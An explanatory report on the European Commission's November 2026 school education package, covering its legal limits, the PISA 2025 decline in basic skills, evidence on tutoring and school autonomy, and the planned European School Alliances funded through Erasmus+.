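# The European Commission's November 2026 school education package on basic skills, teacher shortages and AI

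## What the Commission presented and what power it has over schools

The Education and Skills Package is a set of proposals and initiatives for schools and vocational training. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), presented it on 5 November 2026 under Roxana Mînzatu, its executive vice-president for social rights and skills. EUbusiness, in *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026), reported four priorities: raise pupils' achievement in basic skills, use digital and AI tools well in education, strengthen the teaching profession, and make vocational education and training more agile and better connected. Basic skills are reading, mathematics and science, and the EU also includes digital and citizenship skills.

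The immediate reason for the package was poor results in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which showed in September that about a third of the EU's pupils fall short of the minimum level in mathematics. Mînzatu called this a matter of "democracy and competitiveness" as well as of education.

The package does not change any country's school law. The Brussels Times headlined its report *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026), but any sweeping reforms will have to come from the 27 national governments and, in some countries, from the regions.

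### The documents and their legal status

The main text on schools is a Communication, COM(2026) 770. A Communication is a policy paper in which the Commission sets out its own views and plans. Ministers do not vote on it, and it is not legally binding. InfoEUROPA's *Una base educativa más sólida para todos* (2026), a catalogue entry from the European documentation centre at the University of Valencia, lists the text under a Spanish title that translates as "A stronger educational foundation for all in the age of artificial intelligence".

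Two proposals for Council Recommendations accompany it. The first, COM(2026) 785, is about reversing the decline in basic skills (InfoEUROPA, *Propuesta revertir el deterioro de las competencias básicas*, 2026). The second, COM(2026) 795, is called the EU Teachers Agenda and is about making teaching an attractive profession (InfoEUROPA, *Propuesta Agenda de la UE para el profesorado*, 2026). The vocational strategy for 2026–2030 is a separate Communication, COM(2026) 805 (InfoEUROPA, *Estrategia europea de educación 2026-2030*, 2026).

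EDU-EDIC, a consortium through which member states would jointly run digital and AI services for schools, involves a different kind of legal act. In July 2026 the Commission invited comments on its plans in a "call for evidence", the *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, which included a plan to establish the consortium by the Commission's own decision. The remaining items are programmes, pilots and a pledge.

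| Instrument | Legal form | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication on schools, COM(2026) 770 | Commission policy paper | Complete; needs no vote |
| Recommendation on basic skills, COM(2026) 785 | Proposal for a non-binding Council text | Awaits adoption by ministers |
| EU Teachers Agenda, COM(2026) 795 | Proposal for a non-binding Council text | Awaits adoption by ministers |
| Vocational strategy, COM(2026) 805 | Commission policy paper | Complete; its projects start from 2027 |
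| EDU-EDIC | Commission decision, under the July plan | Depends on the member states that take part |
| European School Alliances | Partnerships with Erasmus+ grants | Dedicated support from 2027; 100 a year is an ambition for later |
| EU Network of Advisory and Support Services | Network, with Erasmus+ money for 30 regional services | Starts in 2027 |
| Teacher Academies 2.0 | Erasmus+ partnerships | Start in 2027 |
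| AI Literacy Certificate | Commission pilot | Starts in the school year 2027/28 |
| European Healthy Screens Pledge | Voluntary pledge | The Commission has yet to propose it |

Erasmus+ is the EU's funding programme for education, training, youth and sport. Its money comes from the EU's long-term budget (the multiannual financial framework), which sets spending for several years at a time. The next budget starts in 2028, so measures starting in 2027 can draw on the current one, while the figure of 100 School Alliances a year depends on the next.

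### Why the EU can only support and advise

The EU can act only where its treaties allow, and they give it very little power over education. Articles 165 and 166 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which cover education and vocational training respectively, leave the content of teaching and the organisation of the system to the member states. The European Commission restated this in its *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), a text on skills and jobs dated 24 November, less than three weeks after it presented the package. It described its role there as supporting quality education, encouraging countries to cooperate and helping them learn from one another.

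Article 165 gives the EU two tools. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, can adopt "incentive measures", which in practice means funding programmes such as Erasmus+, but they cannot use these measures to harmonise national laws. The Council can also adopt recommendations proposed by the Commission. Most of the school part of the package uses one of these tools, offering either grants to schools and authorities that apply or advice to governments. EDU-EDIC is an exception because the model for such consortia comes from the Digital Decade Policy Programme 2030, an EU decision on digital policy, but it also depends on countries volunteering to take part.

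The Teachers Agenda has a wider legal basis. In the call for evidence, the European Commission based the teachers' strand on Article 292, the general provision on recommendations, and on two points of Article 153(1), which cover working conditions and equality between women and men at work. The Commission thus treats teachers as employees as well as part of the school system, which allows it to raise matters such as workload.

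Article 153(5) excludes pay, however, so the EU can advise governments to make teaching more attractive but cannot set teachers' salaries. The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), the federation of teachers' unions, answered the call for evidence on behalf of 4.9 million teachers and education staff. Its requests included attractive salaries, and it wanted the Teachers Agenda to be the cornerstone of the package.

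### What a Council Recommendation can do

A Council Recommendation starts as a Commission proposal. Ministers negotiate the wording, often change it, and adopt it in the Council as collective advice to their own governments. It has no binding force under Article 288 of the treaty, so it cannot require a government to hire teachers, rewrite a curriculum or pay for tutoring, and the Commission cannot take a government to court for ignoring it.

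The Teachers Agenda has a close precedent. In November 2024 the Council adopted a recommendation on careers in higher education, which IEU Monitoring (2024) summarised as "encouraging" EU countries to make such careers more attractive and sustainable. The Council asked them to recognise that academic careers take different paths and to value teaching as well as research. Governments could decide whether and how to follow the recommendation.

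In July the European Commission described the effects it expected the package to have over time. The package would first make policymakers more aware of what is going wrong in schools and give the subject more political weight, and countries would share more of what works. In the medium term, this should lead to more evidence-based policies and to support that reaches the right schools. The Commission expected fewer low achievers and a weaker link between social background and results only in the longer term. It named education policymakers as the primary beneficiaries, with learners and teachers benefiting "ultimately". Each step depends on a decision by someone other than the Commission, which is a reason for caution about the long-term effects.

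The EU can also monitor progress, which the Commission intends to do through existing surveys, its yearly Education and Training Monitor and the European Semester, the EU's annual coordination of economic and social policy. Some recommendations are more firmly tied to the Semester than others. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 9 March 2026 on human capital* (2026) is based on Article 148(4), which belongs to employment policy. In its November proposal for a successor, the European Commission explained that it later includes the areas of concern from such a text in its country reports, where relevant, and that these may lead to recommendations to individual countries. The two school proposals have a different legal basis and no such direct link to the Semester. However, the proposed successor cites the school package among its starting points, so the package's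 subjects may still enter the Semester through it.

The record of advice on basic skills is not encouraging. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Basic Skills* (2025) reviewed two earlier Council Recommendations. It credited the one on training for low-skilled adults with "some progress" and said that the one on success at school had provided a framework for action, but that more remained to be done. In 2024 the Council also addressed recommendations on basic skills to 15 individual countries. Meanwhile, the share of underachievers among 15-year-olds was moving further from the EU's target of below 15%. This does not prove the advice was useless, because results might have fallen faster without it, and the pandemic came in between. But the case for two more recommendations cannot rest on the success of the earlier ones.

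### From the Union of Skills to the November package

Most of the package's ideas date from 5 March 2025, when the Commission published the Union of Skills, a broad strategy for education, training and recruitment. The motive was largely economic. The European Commission's *Union of Skills* (2025) says that Europe produces too few skilled graduates and retrains too few workers, and that these problems begin at school. The strategy drew on two reports about the EU economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. According to the European Commission's *Investing in people for a competitive European Union*, it aimed to raise basic and advanced skills, let people renew them throughout their working lives, help firms recruit across borders and keep talent in Europe.

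The Action Plan on Basic Skills, published the same day, addressed the problem in schools. It counted 18 million underachieving pupils in the EU and set out the five-part definition of basic skills that the package uses. Digital skill, for instance, means "confident, critical and responsible engagement with digital technologies", including media literacy and online safety. Citizenship means the ability to take part in civic life with some grasp of how laws, politics and the economy work. The European Commission argued that digital skills now deserve the same priority as the others. But the plan also blamed overloaded curricula for crowding out basic skills, and a longer list of basics may add to the load unless schools teach the new ones within existing subjects.

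Several commitments in the plan relate directly to the November 2026 package. The Commission promised to pilot the first European School Alliances and present an "EU Teachers and Trainers Agenda" in 2026. The plan's main item was a Basic Skills Support Scheme, also to be piloted that year, in which the Commission would work with interested countries on measures such as early testing, extra learning time, tutoring and help for parents. The plan invited governments to declare their interest and to set their own national targets for low achievers and top performers.

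A year later, in March 2026, the European Union's brochure *Union of skills* (2026) still listed the vocational strategy and the "education package" as two separate initiatives for the coming months. It described a "2030 Roadmap for digital education and skills" as part of the education package.

The call for evidence followed on 30 July 2026. By then the roadmap's date had moved to 2040 and its subject had widened to "quality education for all". The Commission planned three strands of action:

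- on basic skills, help for governments with measures such as tutoring, evidence-based teaching and better teacher education, with most attention to disadvantaged pupils;
- on teachers, better careers and working conditions, to ease shortages in a workforce of which 40% is aged 50 or over;
- on digital education, shared infrastructure that would make schools less dependent on non-European suppliers of cloud storage, learning platforms and AI tools, along with AI literacy and online safety.

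Responses to the call for evidence were due by 8 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (2026). Respondents had forty days, many of them in the school holidays. The new PISA results were also due in September, so few respondents can have used them. The Commission held no separate public consultation. It asked researchers for studies, especially reviews of the research in a field, and conceded that existing measures were fragmented, "with limited evidence of what works".

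The Commission also did not prepare an impact assessment, the study of likely costs and effects that it produces for major legislation. It reasoned that the package reflects the EU's supporting role, extends none of its regulatory powers and commits no government to anything, so the impact will depend on what member states do. This reasoning is hard to fault legally. But without an assessment, the Commission did not have to estimate what a ministry would spend and might gain by following the advice, figures an education minister would want to take to a finance minister.

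Some titles and priorities had changed by November. The 2040 Roadmap was a working title, and the main Communication's title refers instead to the age of AI. The basic skills proposal, known in July by the phrase "connecting schools and learning together", now has a title about reversing a decline. The Commission had also dropped "Trainers" from the name of what in 2025 was the "Teachers and Trainers Agenda". It had added vocational education as a fourth priority and put the word "skills" in the package's title. The July text mentioned vocational schools, chiefly because they too lack teachers, but had no strand for them.

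The package also includes a vocational strategy, which is separate from its school measures and aimed as much at employers as at classrooms. EUbusiness described three main initiatives. A European Sectoral Training Accelerator, with a pilot in 2027, will work with industry partners to develop short training modules with shared quality standards, which vocational schools can add to their national programmes. From 2028, companies and vocational institutions will jointly set up new training centres, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. An online-style "mobility marketplace" is meant to help learners and apprentices find training abroad. The strategy focuses on sectors with strong demand for workers, including energy, manufacturing, healthcare and construction, as Xinhua reported in *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). National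 authorities keep control of vocational programmes too, and no country has to adopt the modules.

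## The fall in basic skills and the reforms proposed to governments

The Commission begins its case for a Recommendation on basic skills with results from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000, usually every three years. It covers a sample of pupils in the seventh grade or above. Pupils must apply their knowledge to everyday situations, so a country's score is a poor measure of how well they have memorised the national curriculum.

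### What a pupil below Level 2 cannot do

The OECD reports PISA results as points on a scale, which it divides into levels. In science, Level 2 begins at 410 points and Level 5 at 633. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) describes Level 2 as the minimum that every student should reach by the end of secondary education. The EU counts pupils below Level 2 as underachievers and pupils at Level 5 or 6 as top performers.

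Finding evidence in a table that supports a claim is a Level 2 skill, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. For example, a question might show how quickly bread goes mouldy at several temperatures and ask which figures support the claim that warmth speeds up the mould. Pupils just below Level 2 can often recognise the right scientific idea when it is simple and familiar, but they cannot reliably use it to weigh evidence. In mathematics, the OECD's usual examples of Level 2 tasks are comparing the lengths of two routes and converting a price into another currency. A pupil below this level may do a sum correctly once someone has set it out, but often cannot work out which sum is needed.

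Pupils just above and just below the line differ very little. Cyprus averaged 411 in science, one point above the line, which suggests that roughly half its pupils are underachievers. A small change in scores there could move many pupils across the line.

### The 2025 results and the EU's targets

The Commission published its own analysis of the EU results on 5 October. Among 15-year-olds, 33.9% underachieved in mathematics, 31.3% in reading and 25.9% in science (The Brussels Times, *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school*, 2026). In 2022 the shares were 29.5% in mathematics and 26.2% in reading (Agence Europe, *Education and Training Monitor 2024*, 2024), and 24.2% in science (Agence Europe, *Results of 2022 PISA study confront EU with twin challenge*). The target is below 15% in all three subjects by 2030.

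| Share of underachievers in the EU | 2012 (approx.) | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly change, 2022–2025 | Yearly change needed to reach 15% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22% | 29.5% | 33.9% | +1.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Reading | 18% | 26.2% | 31.3% | +1.7 points | −3.3 points |
| Science | 17% | 24.2% | 25.9% | +0.6 points | −2.2 points |

In a class of 30 with average results, about ten pupils underachieve in mathematics. In 2012 the number would have been six or seven, and the target is no more than four or five.

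The EU will almost certainly miss the target. Among member states with comparable results, Slovakia cut science underachievement the most between 2022 and 2025, by 4.1 percentage points, or about 1.4 a year. If the whole EU matched that pace, it would still miss the science target, which is the closest of the three to being met. The OECD is moving PISA to a four-year cycle, so the next test is due in 2029. The pupils who will take it were already 12 or 13 when the Commission presented its package, and ministers have yet to adopt the Recommendation.

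Some countries are much closer to the 15% target than others. Estonia is the only member state where fewer than 15% of pupils underachieve in science. Its average science score was 527, against 425 in Romania, 421 in Bulgaria and 411 in Cyprus. Poland ranked second in the EU in mathematics, according to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site. In Cyprus, 53.2% of pupils underachieved in mathematics in 2022, up from 36.9% in 2018, according to *EU Flags Weak Basic Skills Among Cypriot Students* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

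Scores have also fallen in countries with a strong reputation for schooling. The OECD found that reading scores since 2015 have fallen at an average rate of 62 points per decade in the Netherlands, 61 in Slovenia and 55 in Finland. It estimates that pupils around the age of 15 gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. Despite its fall, Finland still scores above the OECD average in all three subjects.

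The teachers' unions made a related objection to rankings in ETUCE's *PISA 2025* (2026), a statement of 8 September. They called the results worrying, but warned governments against "simplistic conclusions" and asked them to read the results alongside national data and PISA's own findings on school life. They also opposed more testing and more pressure on schools. The statistics support their objection to rankings, because Germany's science score of 486 is statistically indistinguishable from the scores of at least ten other member states. But the case that skills have fallen still holds, since the decline appears in all three subjects and across many countries.

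The share of top performers is also falling. In 2025 they made up 6.8% of the EU's pupils in mathematics, 6.4% in science and 4.8% in reading. In 2022 the shares were 7.9% in mathematics and 6.9% in science, according to Politis. The Commission's Union of Skills strategy of March 2025 set a goal of at least 15% by 2030, according to a briefing by the European Platform for Rehabilitation (EPR). By October 2026 the EU target was at least 12%, after a Council Resolution updated the targets for 2026–2030 to cover excellence and equity. No member state meets the 12% target in reading or science, and only two do in mathematics. Even Estonia falls short in science, with 11.3%, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *PISA 2025* (2026).

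### The gap between rich and poor pupils

PISA ranks pupils within each country by their parents' education, their parents' jobs and what the family owns. The top quarter counts as advantaged and the bottom quarter as disadvantaged. In the EU, disadvantaged pupils are about four times as likely as advantaged ones to underachieve in science, while advantaged pupils are about eight times as likely to be top performers.

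The average gap in science across the OECD is 85 points. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) equates this to about four years of learning, but the OECD's chapter on the results advises against such conversions because pupils progress at different speeds in different countries. The gap exceeds 100 points in Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia. Estonia's gap is 68 points (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, 2026), which shows that a country can achieve good average results without a wide gap.

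The gap in science scores between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils narrowed by 13 points between 2022 and 2025, as advantaged pupils lost 8 points and disadvantaged pupils' scores did not change significantly. In reading, advantaged pupils lost 20 points and disadvantaged pupils lost 4. A narrower gap is therefore not enough for a government to judge its policy a success.

Meanwhile, the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils, regardless of background, grew. The OECD's report *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* describes it as the widest PISA has recorded in any subject. This gap can grow while the gap between rich and poor pupils shrinks, because family background accounts for only about 12% of the variation in science scores within a country. Helping only poor pupils would therefore miss many underachievers, although poor pupils are much more likely to underachieve.

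### Why results have fallen

Researchers cannot use PISA data to establish why scores have fallen, because the test takes a new sample of pupils each time and does not follow the same children. It can show that two things changed together, across countries or over time, but not whether one caused the other. The OECD's most detailed discussion concerns reading, where scores have fallen most.

The OECD checked whether the PISA test itself had caused the decline and judged this unlikely. But between 2018 and 2025, the share of pupils who answered simple reading questions quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% to 11%. Pupils also reported making less effort, and their results fell more in the later parts of the test. The test has no consequences for the pupils who take it, so part of the decline may reflect lower motivation on the day. Lower motivation is unlikely to explain all of the decline,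 since performance fell even on the first reading questions, before pupils had time to tire. The cause still matters for reform, because tutoring is a better remedy for pupils who cannot understand a text than for those who see no reason to try.

The timing of the pandemic most closely matches the decline in mathematics. Average mathematics scores in OECD countries with long records stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply, but reading scores had been declining since about 2012. After the previous PISA round, the European Commission (2024) similarly concluded that COVID-19 had probably contributed, but that results in several countries were already getting worse before it.

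The length of school closures is a poor predictor of later changes in scores. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, yet its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. The pandemic may still have contributed to the decline, because countries taught remotely with varying success and the disruption may have changed habits. For instance, the share of fourth-grade pupils across OECD countries who were absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

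Screens are a plausible cause of the decline in reading because pupils have struggled most with longer texts, and more pupils reported spending over an hour a day on social networks or video games in 2025 than in 2022. The OECD's report on the 2025 results found that moderate use of digital devices for learning goes with better science scores, while excessive use and distraction go with worse ones. But weak readers may also spend more time on their phones because they find reading hard. And smartphones spread through most countries at about the same time, so it is hard to judge their overall effect by comparing countries.

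Social inequality explains much about who underachieves, but it is a weak explanation for the recent decline in results. Advantaged pupils' results fell more than those of poor pupils, and the link between background and scores weakened. If growing disadvantage among poor pupils had driven the decline, their results should have fallen most.

**Teacher supply** is the unions' main concern. ETUCE pointed out that only 28.8% of pupils in OECD countries attend schools that report no teacher shortage, and that pupils' reports of support from their teachers predict science results better than other features of a school. The evidence on support is also correlational. The OECD found a correlation of 0.32 between changes in science scores and changes in the share of pupils who say their teacher keeps explaining until they understand. One change therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation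 in the other. Teachers also lose more class time to keeping order, 16% in 2024 against 13% in 2018.

**Changes in who takes the test** matter most in countries such as Cambodia and Morocco, which have recently brought many more teenagers into secondary school. Average scores there can fall simply because pupils who would once have dropped out now take the test. Head teachers in OECD countries report more refugees, pupils with special needs and pupils who speak another language at home, but the OECD found that changes in the pupil mix do not explain the overall fall. Many schools may still lack the staff to teach a more varied class well.

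The OECD concluded that many small causes together produced the fall in basic skills. This is probably right, but it doesn't rank the causes, so it is little help to an education minister choosing where to spend first. The case for a reform has to rest on evidence that the reform itself works.

### What the Commission asks of governments

According to EUbusiness, the proposed Recommendation mainly asks governments to direct reforms and money towards basic skills, let schools and teachers make more of their own decisions, make more use of research on what works, and give schools more practical help. A Recommendation comes with no funding, so national, regional or local budgets would pay for most of the resulting measures.

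#### Targeted reforms and investment

Higher spending does not by itself produce better results. The OECD's *Foreword* gives the example of Luxembourg, which spends a total of 288,521 dollars per student over several years of schooling. Ireland, France and Italy spend less than half as much and have higher science scores. Luxembourg is unusual in having very high wages and many pupils who learn in a second or third language, so the comparison does not show that money is useless, but it does support the Commission's emphasis on what the money is spent on.

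Whether extra money should go to the weakest schools depends on the country. In Germany, the Netherlands, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, at least half of the variation in science scores lies between schools. Weak pupils there tend to attend the same schools, so extra money for those schools will reach many of them. In Finland, less than a tenth of the variation does, so money for the weakest schools would miss most underachievers, who sit in ordinary classes with stronger pupils.

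Many pupils also struggle in several subjects. The OECD estimates that 29% of 15-year-olds in its member countries are below Level 2 in all three subjects. This estimate assumes that the 12% of the age group not covered by the test would also be below Level 2 in all three. Only 6% are below that level in mathematics alone, so separate programmes for each subject would often serve the same children.

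Tutoring, one of the measures in the Commission's July plans, has the best evidence of any targeted measure. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined the results of 96 trials in which pupils were randomly assigned to tutoring. On average, tutoring raised test results by 0.37 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and is roughly 100 points on the PISA scale. Trained teachers and teaching assistants achieved more than volunteers or parents, and sessions during the school day usually worked better than sessions after it.

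Most of those trials took place in the United States, but Europe has good evidence too. *Apart but Connected* (Carlana and La Ferrara, 2021) reports a trial in which university students gave Italian lower secondary pupils free online tutoring during the pandemic. There were more applicants than tutors, so the researchers assigned places at random, and they found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. *Online tutoring works* (Gortazar, Hupkau and Roldán-Monés, 2024) evaluates an eight-week programme in Spain in which qualified mathematics teachers taught disadvantaged pupils in pairs, online and after school. Mathematics test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

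Tutoring can also help older pupils, which matters because the target is measured at age 15. *Not Too Late* (Guryan et al., 2023) reported two trials in Chicago secondary schools, where tutors worked daily with pairs of pupils. Mathematics scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations. The programme cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year, even though the tutors were not qualified teachers.

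The evidence is less encouraging for large tutoring programmes of the kind a ministry would run. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, reviewed 265 randomised trials. Among the trials most like a large public programme judged by standardised tests, the average effect was only a third to a half as large as in the full sample. It is harder to recruit good tutors, keep groups small and get pupils to attend in a big programme.

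Tutoring is worth paying for, but a rough calculation shows that it cannot meet the EU target alone, even if every underachiever in the EU receives it. If mathematics scores follow a bell curve and tutoring has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a reasonable figure for a large programme, the share of underachievers would fall from 33.9% to about 27%. With the full 0.37 from the earlier review, it would fall to about 22%. Reaching the target of 15% would take a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for every underachiever.

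Outside pressure can also prompt targeted reform. In 2025, according to Politis, the Council called on Cyprus to improve pupils' core skills, and the Commission approved a project to help it do so. This advice was for one country and came with practical help, so it was more specific than the proposed Recommendation, which goes to all 27 governments.

#### Autonomy for schools and teachers

Supporters of autonomy argue that head teachers know their pupils and staff better than a ministry does. A school that can choose its teaching materials, timetable or staff can respond faster when pupils fall behind. But a school with weak leadership may use this freedom badly, and one with few resources may gain little from it.

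The broadest study, *Does School Autonomy Make Sense Everywhere?* (Hanushek, Link and Woessmann, 2013), found that greater school autonomy raised achievement in rich and high-performing countries and lowered it in poorer and low-performing ones. It used PISA results from 2000 to 2009 for more than a million pupils in 42 countries. It compared results within each country as schools gained or lost autonomy, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. Other reforms may have happened at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it gives a reason to doubt that the same advice suits both Estonia and Bulgaria.

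England, which has changed the status of thousands of schools, provides closer tests. From 1988, state schools could leave local authority control if parents voted for it. *The Performance and Competitive Effects of School Autonomy* (Clark, 2009) compared schools where the vote narrowly passed with schools where it narrowly failed. The two groups should have been similar before the vote, so later differences are probably due to the change. Exam pass rates rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the schools that left. That standard deviation measures the spread between schools, so the figure is not comparable with the tutoring effects. The schools that left also received extra money, which may explain some of the gain.

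Later reforms turned schools into academies, which are state schools that run themselves outside local authority control. In *The Introduction of Academy Schools to England's Education*, Eyles and Machin (2019) found that results improved in the first wave, when new sponsors took over struggling secondary schools. After 2010 the government also let successful primary schools convert. In *Unexpected School Reform*, Eyles, Machin and McNally (2017) found no improvement from these conversions. The secondary schools had gained new leadership as well as new powers, while the primary schools mostly gained only the powers, so autonomy may have mattered less than who ran the schools.

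These studies all concern the powers of schools. A teacher in an autonomous school may still have little say if the head makes every decision, so the studies offer little direct support for the part of the proposal about teachers' autonomy.

#### Evidence-based practice

Evidence-based practice means choosing teaching methods that have worked in good studies and checking whether they work for a school's own pupils. Head teachers in OECD countries report using data less than before to plan improvements. This decline does not closely match changes in results, since it occurred both in Norway, where reading scores fell steeply, and in Türkiye, where they rose.

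Getting teachers to use research is harder than publishing it. In *Evidence-based Literacy Support* (2017), Lord and colleagues tested several ways of sharing literacy research with more than 10,000 primary schools in England. Some schools received printed summaries or access to online materials, and others were also invited to events. None of this improved pupils' results. A Recommendation that only led ministries to circulate more guidance probably wouldn't improve them either.

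Governments also need to know which of their policies work. The EACEA (2025), the agency that manages the EU's education and culture programmes, described the measures that national systems use against underachievement, from curricula to support for disadvantaged pupils. A ministry can take ideas from this description, but to learn whether a measure raises results, it would have to introduce the measure in some schools first and compare them with similar schools that do not have it yet.

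This part of the proposal is in some tension with school autonomy, because schools that choose their own methods can ignore the research. Governments can ease the tension by leaving the choice to schools while publishing reliable comparisons of methods and paying for training in those that do well.

#### Support at school level

The fourth element is practical help for schools, which would have to make the other three work. Someone must recruit the tutors, timetable their sessions, and notice by October that a pupil has stopped following the lessons. A large school may have a deputy head to do this, but a small one with two vacancies probably does not, and without outside help it will gain little from the freedom to act. The Commission's contribution to this help is the network of advisory services and the School Alliances.

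## School alliances, advisory services and the Erasmus+ money behind them

A European School Alliance would join schools and school authorities from several member states in a long-term partnership, with a measurable plan to improve pupils' results in at least one basic skill. A school with many weak pupils could learn from one elsewhere that has already dealt with the same problem.

### How an Alliance would work

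On 5 November the Commission announced who would belong to an Alliance, what it should achieve and when Erasmus+ support would begin. It did not specify how many schools each Alliance needs, how long it lasts, who judges the results or what happens if pupils' results do not improve. The closest guide to these details is an existing type of Erasmus+ grant, European Partnerships for School Development.

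The 2027 call for applications requires these partnerships to improve learning and teaching in at least one basic skill through long-term cooperation between schools, authorities and associations, according to The Brussels Times' *UK rejoins Erasmus+ as €5.3b fund expands opportunities for 1.6m people* (2026). This closely matches the Commission's description of an Alliance, so the partnerships are very probably the dedicated support it promised for 2027. But the Commission did not call them Alliances when it announced the call on 18 November. Its rulebook for applicants, the *Erasmus+ Programme Guide 2027*, has the same date.

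| | School partnerships in the 2026 Erasmus+ call | School Alliances as announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Schools and school authorities, with teacher and parent associations as possible partners | Schools and school authorities from different member states |
| Leader | School authorities | Not announced |
| Length | Three years | "Long-term" |
| Aim | Better teaching, and more capacity for cross-border cooperation | Better results in at least one basic skill |
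| Plan | Long-term impact plan | Measurable improvement plan |
| Number | 50 in the first round | 100 a year, as an ambition |

Any general school from nursery to upper secondary could join a partnership in 2026. Applicants could come from the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia or Türkiye. The United Kingdom and Switzerland will join Erasmus+ in 2027 if they meet the conditions of their agreements with the EU. The Commission has described the Alliances only as partnerships between member states, so it is unclear whether a school in Oslo or Manchester could join one. The 2027 call also brings in unions and employers' organisations, known as the social partners (EUbusiness, *EU's Erasmus+ 2027 exchange scheme opens with €5.3 bn funding*, 2026).

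Applicants for these partnerships have less freedom than those for ordinary Erasmus+ cooperation projects. *Informatiesessie KA240-SCH Europese partnerschappen voor de ontwikkeling van scholen* (2026), a presentation for Flemish applicants, lists fixed objectives, tasks and budget, and a fixed length of three years. School authorities, which are the bodies that run or oversee schools, such as a municipality, a region or a ministry, take the lead. Their role is important because they can change staffing, training or timetables in all of their schools, whereas a head teacher can make changes in only one.

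For example, a city where many 13-year-olds struggle with fractions could apply with two cities abroad and a few schools from each. Outside experts would score the application, and the national agency that runs Erasmus+ in the lead city's country would use their ranking to choose which projects to fund. The teachers could then watch one another's lessons, agree on a new way to teach fractions, try it for a year and revise it. By the third year, the city should be preparing to use the method in its other schools, since the impact plan is meant to make the work last.

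The requirement that the Alliances' improvement plans be measurable is weak, because a plan could meet it by counting workshops and classroom visits, even if no pupil reads better. A useful plan would name the pupils, the test, the starting level, the target and the date. For instance, an Alliance might aim to raise the share of 13-year-olds who reach the expected level in a mathematics test from 60% to 68% in three years. The plan should also explain which changes in teaching will produce the gain.

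Finding a suitable test is harder across borders. Countries test different subjects at different ages, and some have no national test at the age in question. PISA is no substitute, because it tests only a sample of schools in each country and its next round is in 2029. A separate OECD test, PISA for Schools, gives individual schools results on the same scale, but somebody would have to pay for it and pupils would miss lessons to take it.

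An Alliance that follows the usual Erasmus+ rules would probably lose no money if results did not improve. In cooperation projects, the national agency assesses the final report and can cut the grant if the partners left out agreed work or did it badly, but pupils' scores do not decide the payment. This is for good reason, since schools that could lose money over test results might choose easy targets, drill pupils for the test or stay out if their pupils are very weak. Still, a plan without any consequences is easy to forget, so the Commission could at least require each Alliance to publish its results next to its original target.

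### From exchanges to test results

The purpose of the Alliances has changed since the Commission first proposed them. In the Union of Skills strategy of March 2025, the Commission mainly wanted them to increase exchanges of teachers and pupils and encourage cooperation on teaching. When it opened the 2026 Erasmus+ call in November 2025, the new school partnerships were for experiments with innovative teaching, according to Agence Europe's *2026 Erasmus+ call for proposals is open* (2025). The Commission told applicants that a cooperation project must be built around an idea and go beyond mobility, the EU's term for study, teaching or training abroad.

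Exchanges were still a large part of the 2026 partnerships. One group of tasks covered the quality of teaching and learning, and the other prepared schools for cross-border cooperation, including recognising what pupils learn abroad. The call on EUR-Lex set an application deadline of 9 April 2026, and the first 50 partnerships were due to start on 1 October, five weeks before the Commission presented the package. These 50 are probably the pilot the Commission had promised for 2026, but they applied under the older, broader aims, so their results will be a poor guide to whether Alliances raise achievement in basic skills.

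The new aim is harder to meet than that of an exchange programme, which only has to send enough pupils abroad. A partnership that sets out to improve reading can carry out all its plans without improving it. Schools that mainly want exchanges can still apply for them separately. The deadline for mobility projects in the 2027 call is 18 February, according to InfoEUROPA's *Programa Erasmus+. Convocatoria de propuestas 2027* (2026). Smaller partnerships for newcomers also remain open to schools, according to the European Commission's *Erasmus+ for schools*.

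The Alliances resemble the European Universities, which are cross-border university alliances that Erasmus+ has funded since 2019. There are more than 60 such alliances, with over 500 member institutions. They create joint courses and degrees and make it easier for students to spend part of their studies at a partner university. In recent calls, a full alliance could receive up to €14.4 million over four years.

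A university is much better placed for such cooperation than a school because it designs its own courses, hires its own staff and usually has an office for international work. A primary school must follow a national curriculum, and its head teacher may also teach. Universities can also count joint degrees and student exchanges as results in themselves, while the School Alliances must raise achievement, which depends on much more than the partnership.

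The university alliances also show that such partnerships may need public money beyond a single grant. Unite!'s *Erasmus+ 2026* (2025), a notice from one of the alliances, describes a €145.6 million call that would support university alliances for two years, until the next long-term budget begins. Alliances that had already received Erasmus+ money under the 2022 call could apply. A school partnership with a three-year grant will also have to work out how to continue when the grant ends, and few schools could pay for travel, translation and a coordinator's salary from their own budgets.

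### What Erasmus+ will pay in 2027

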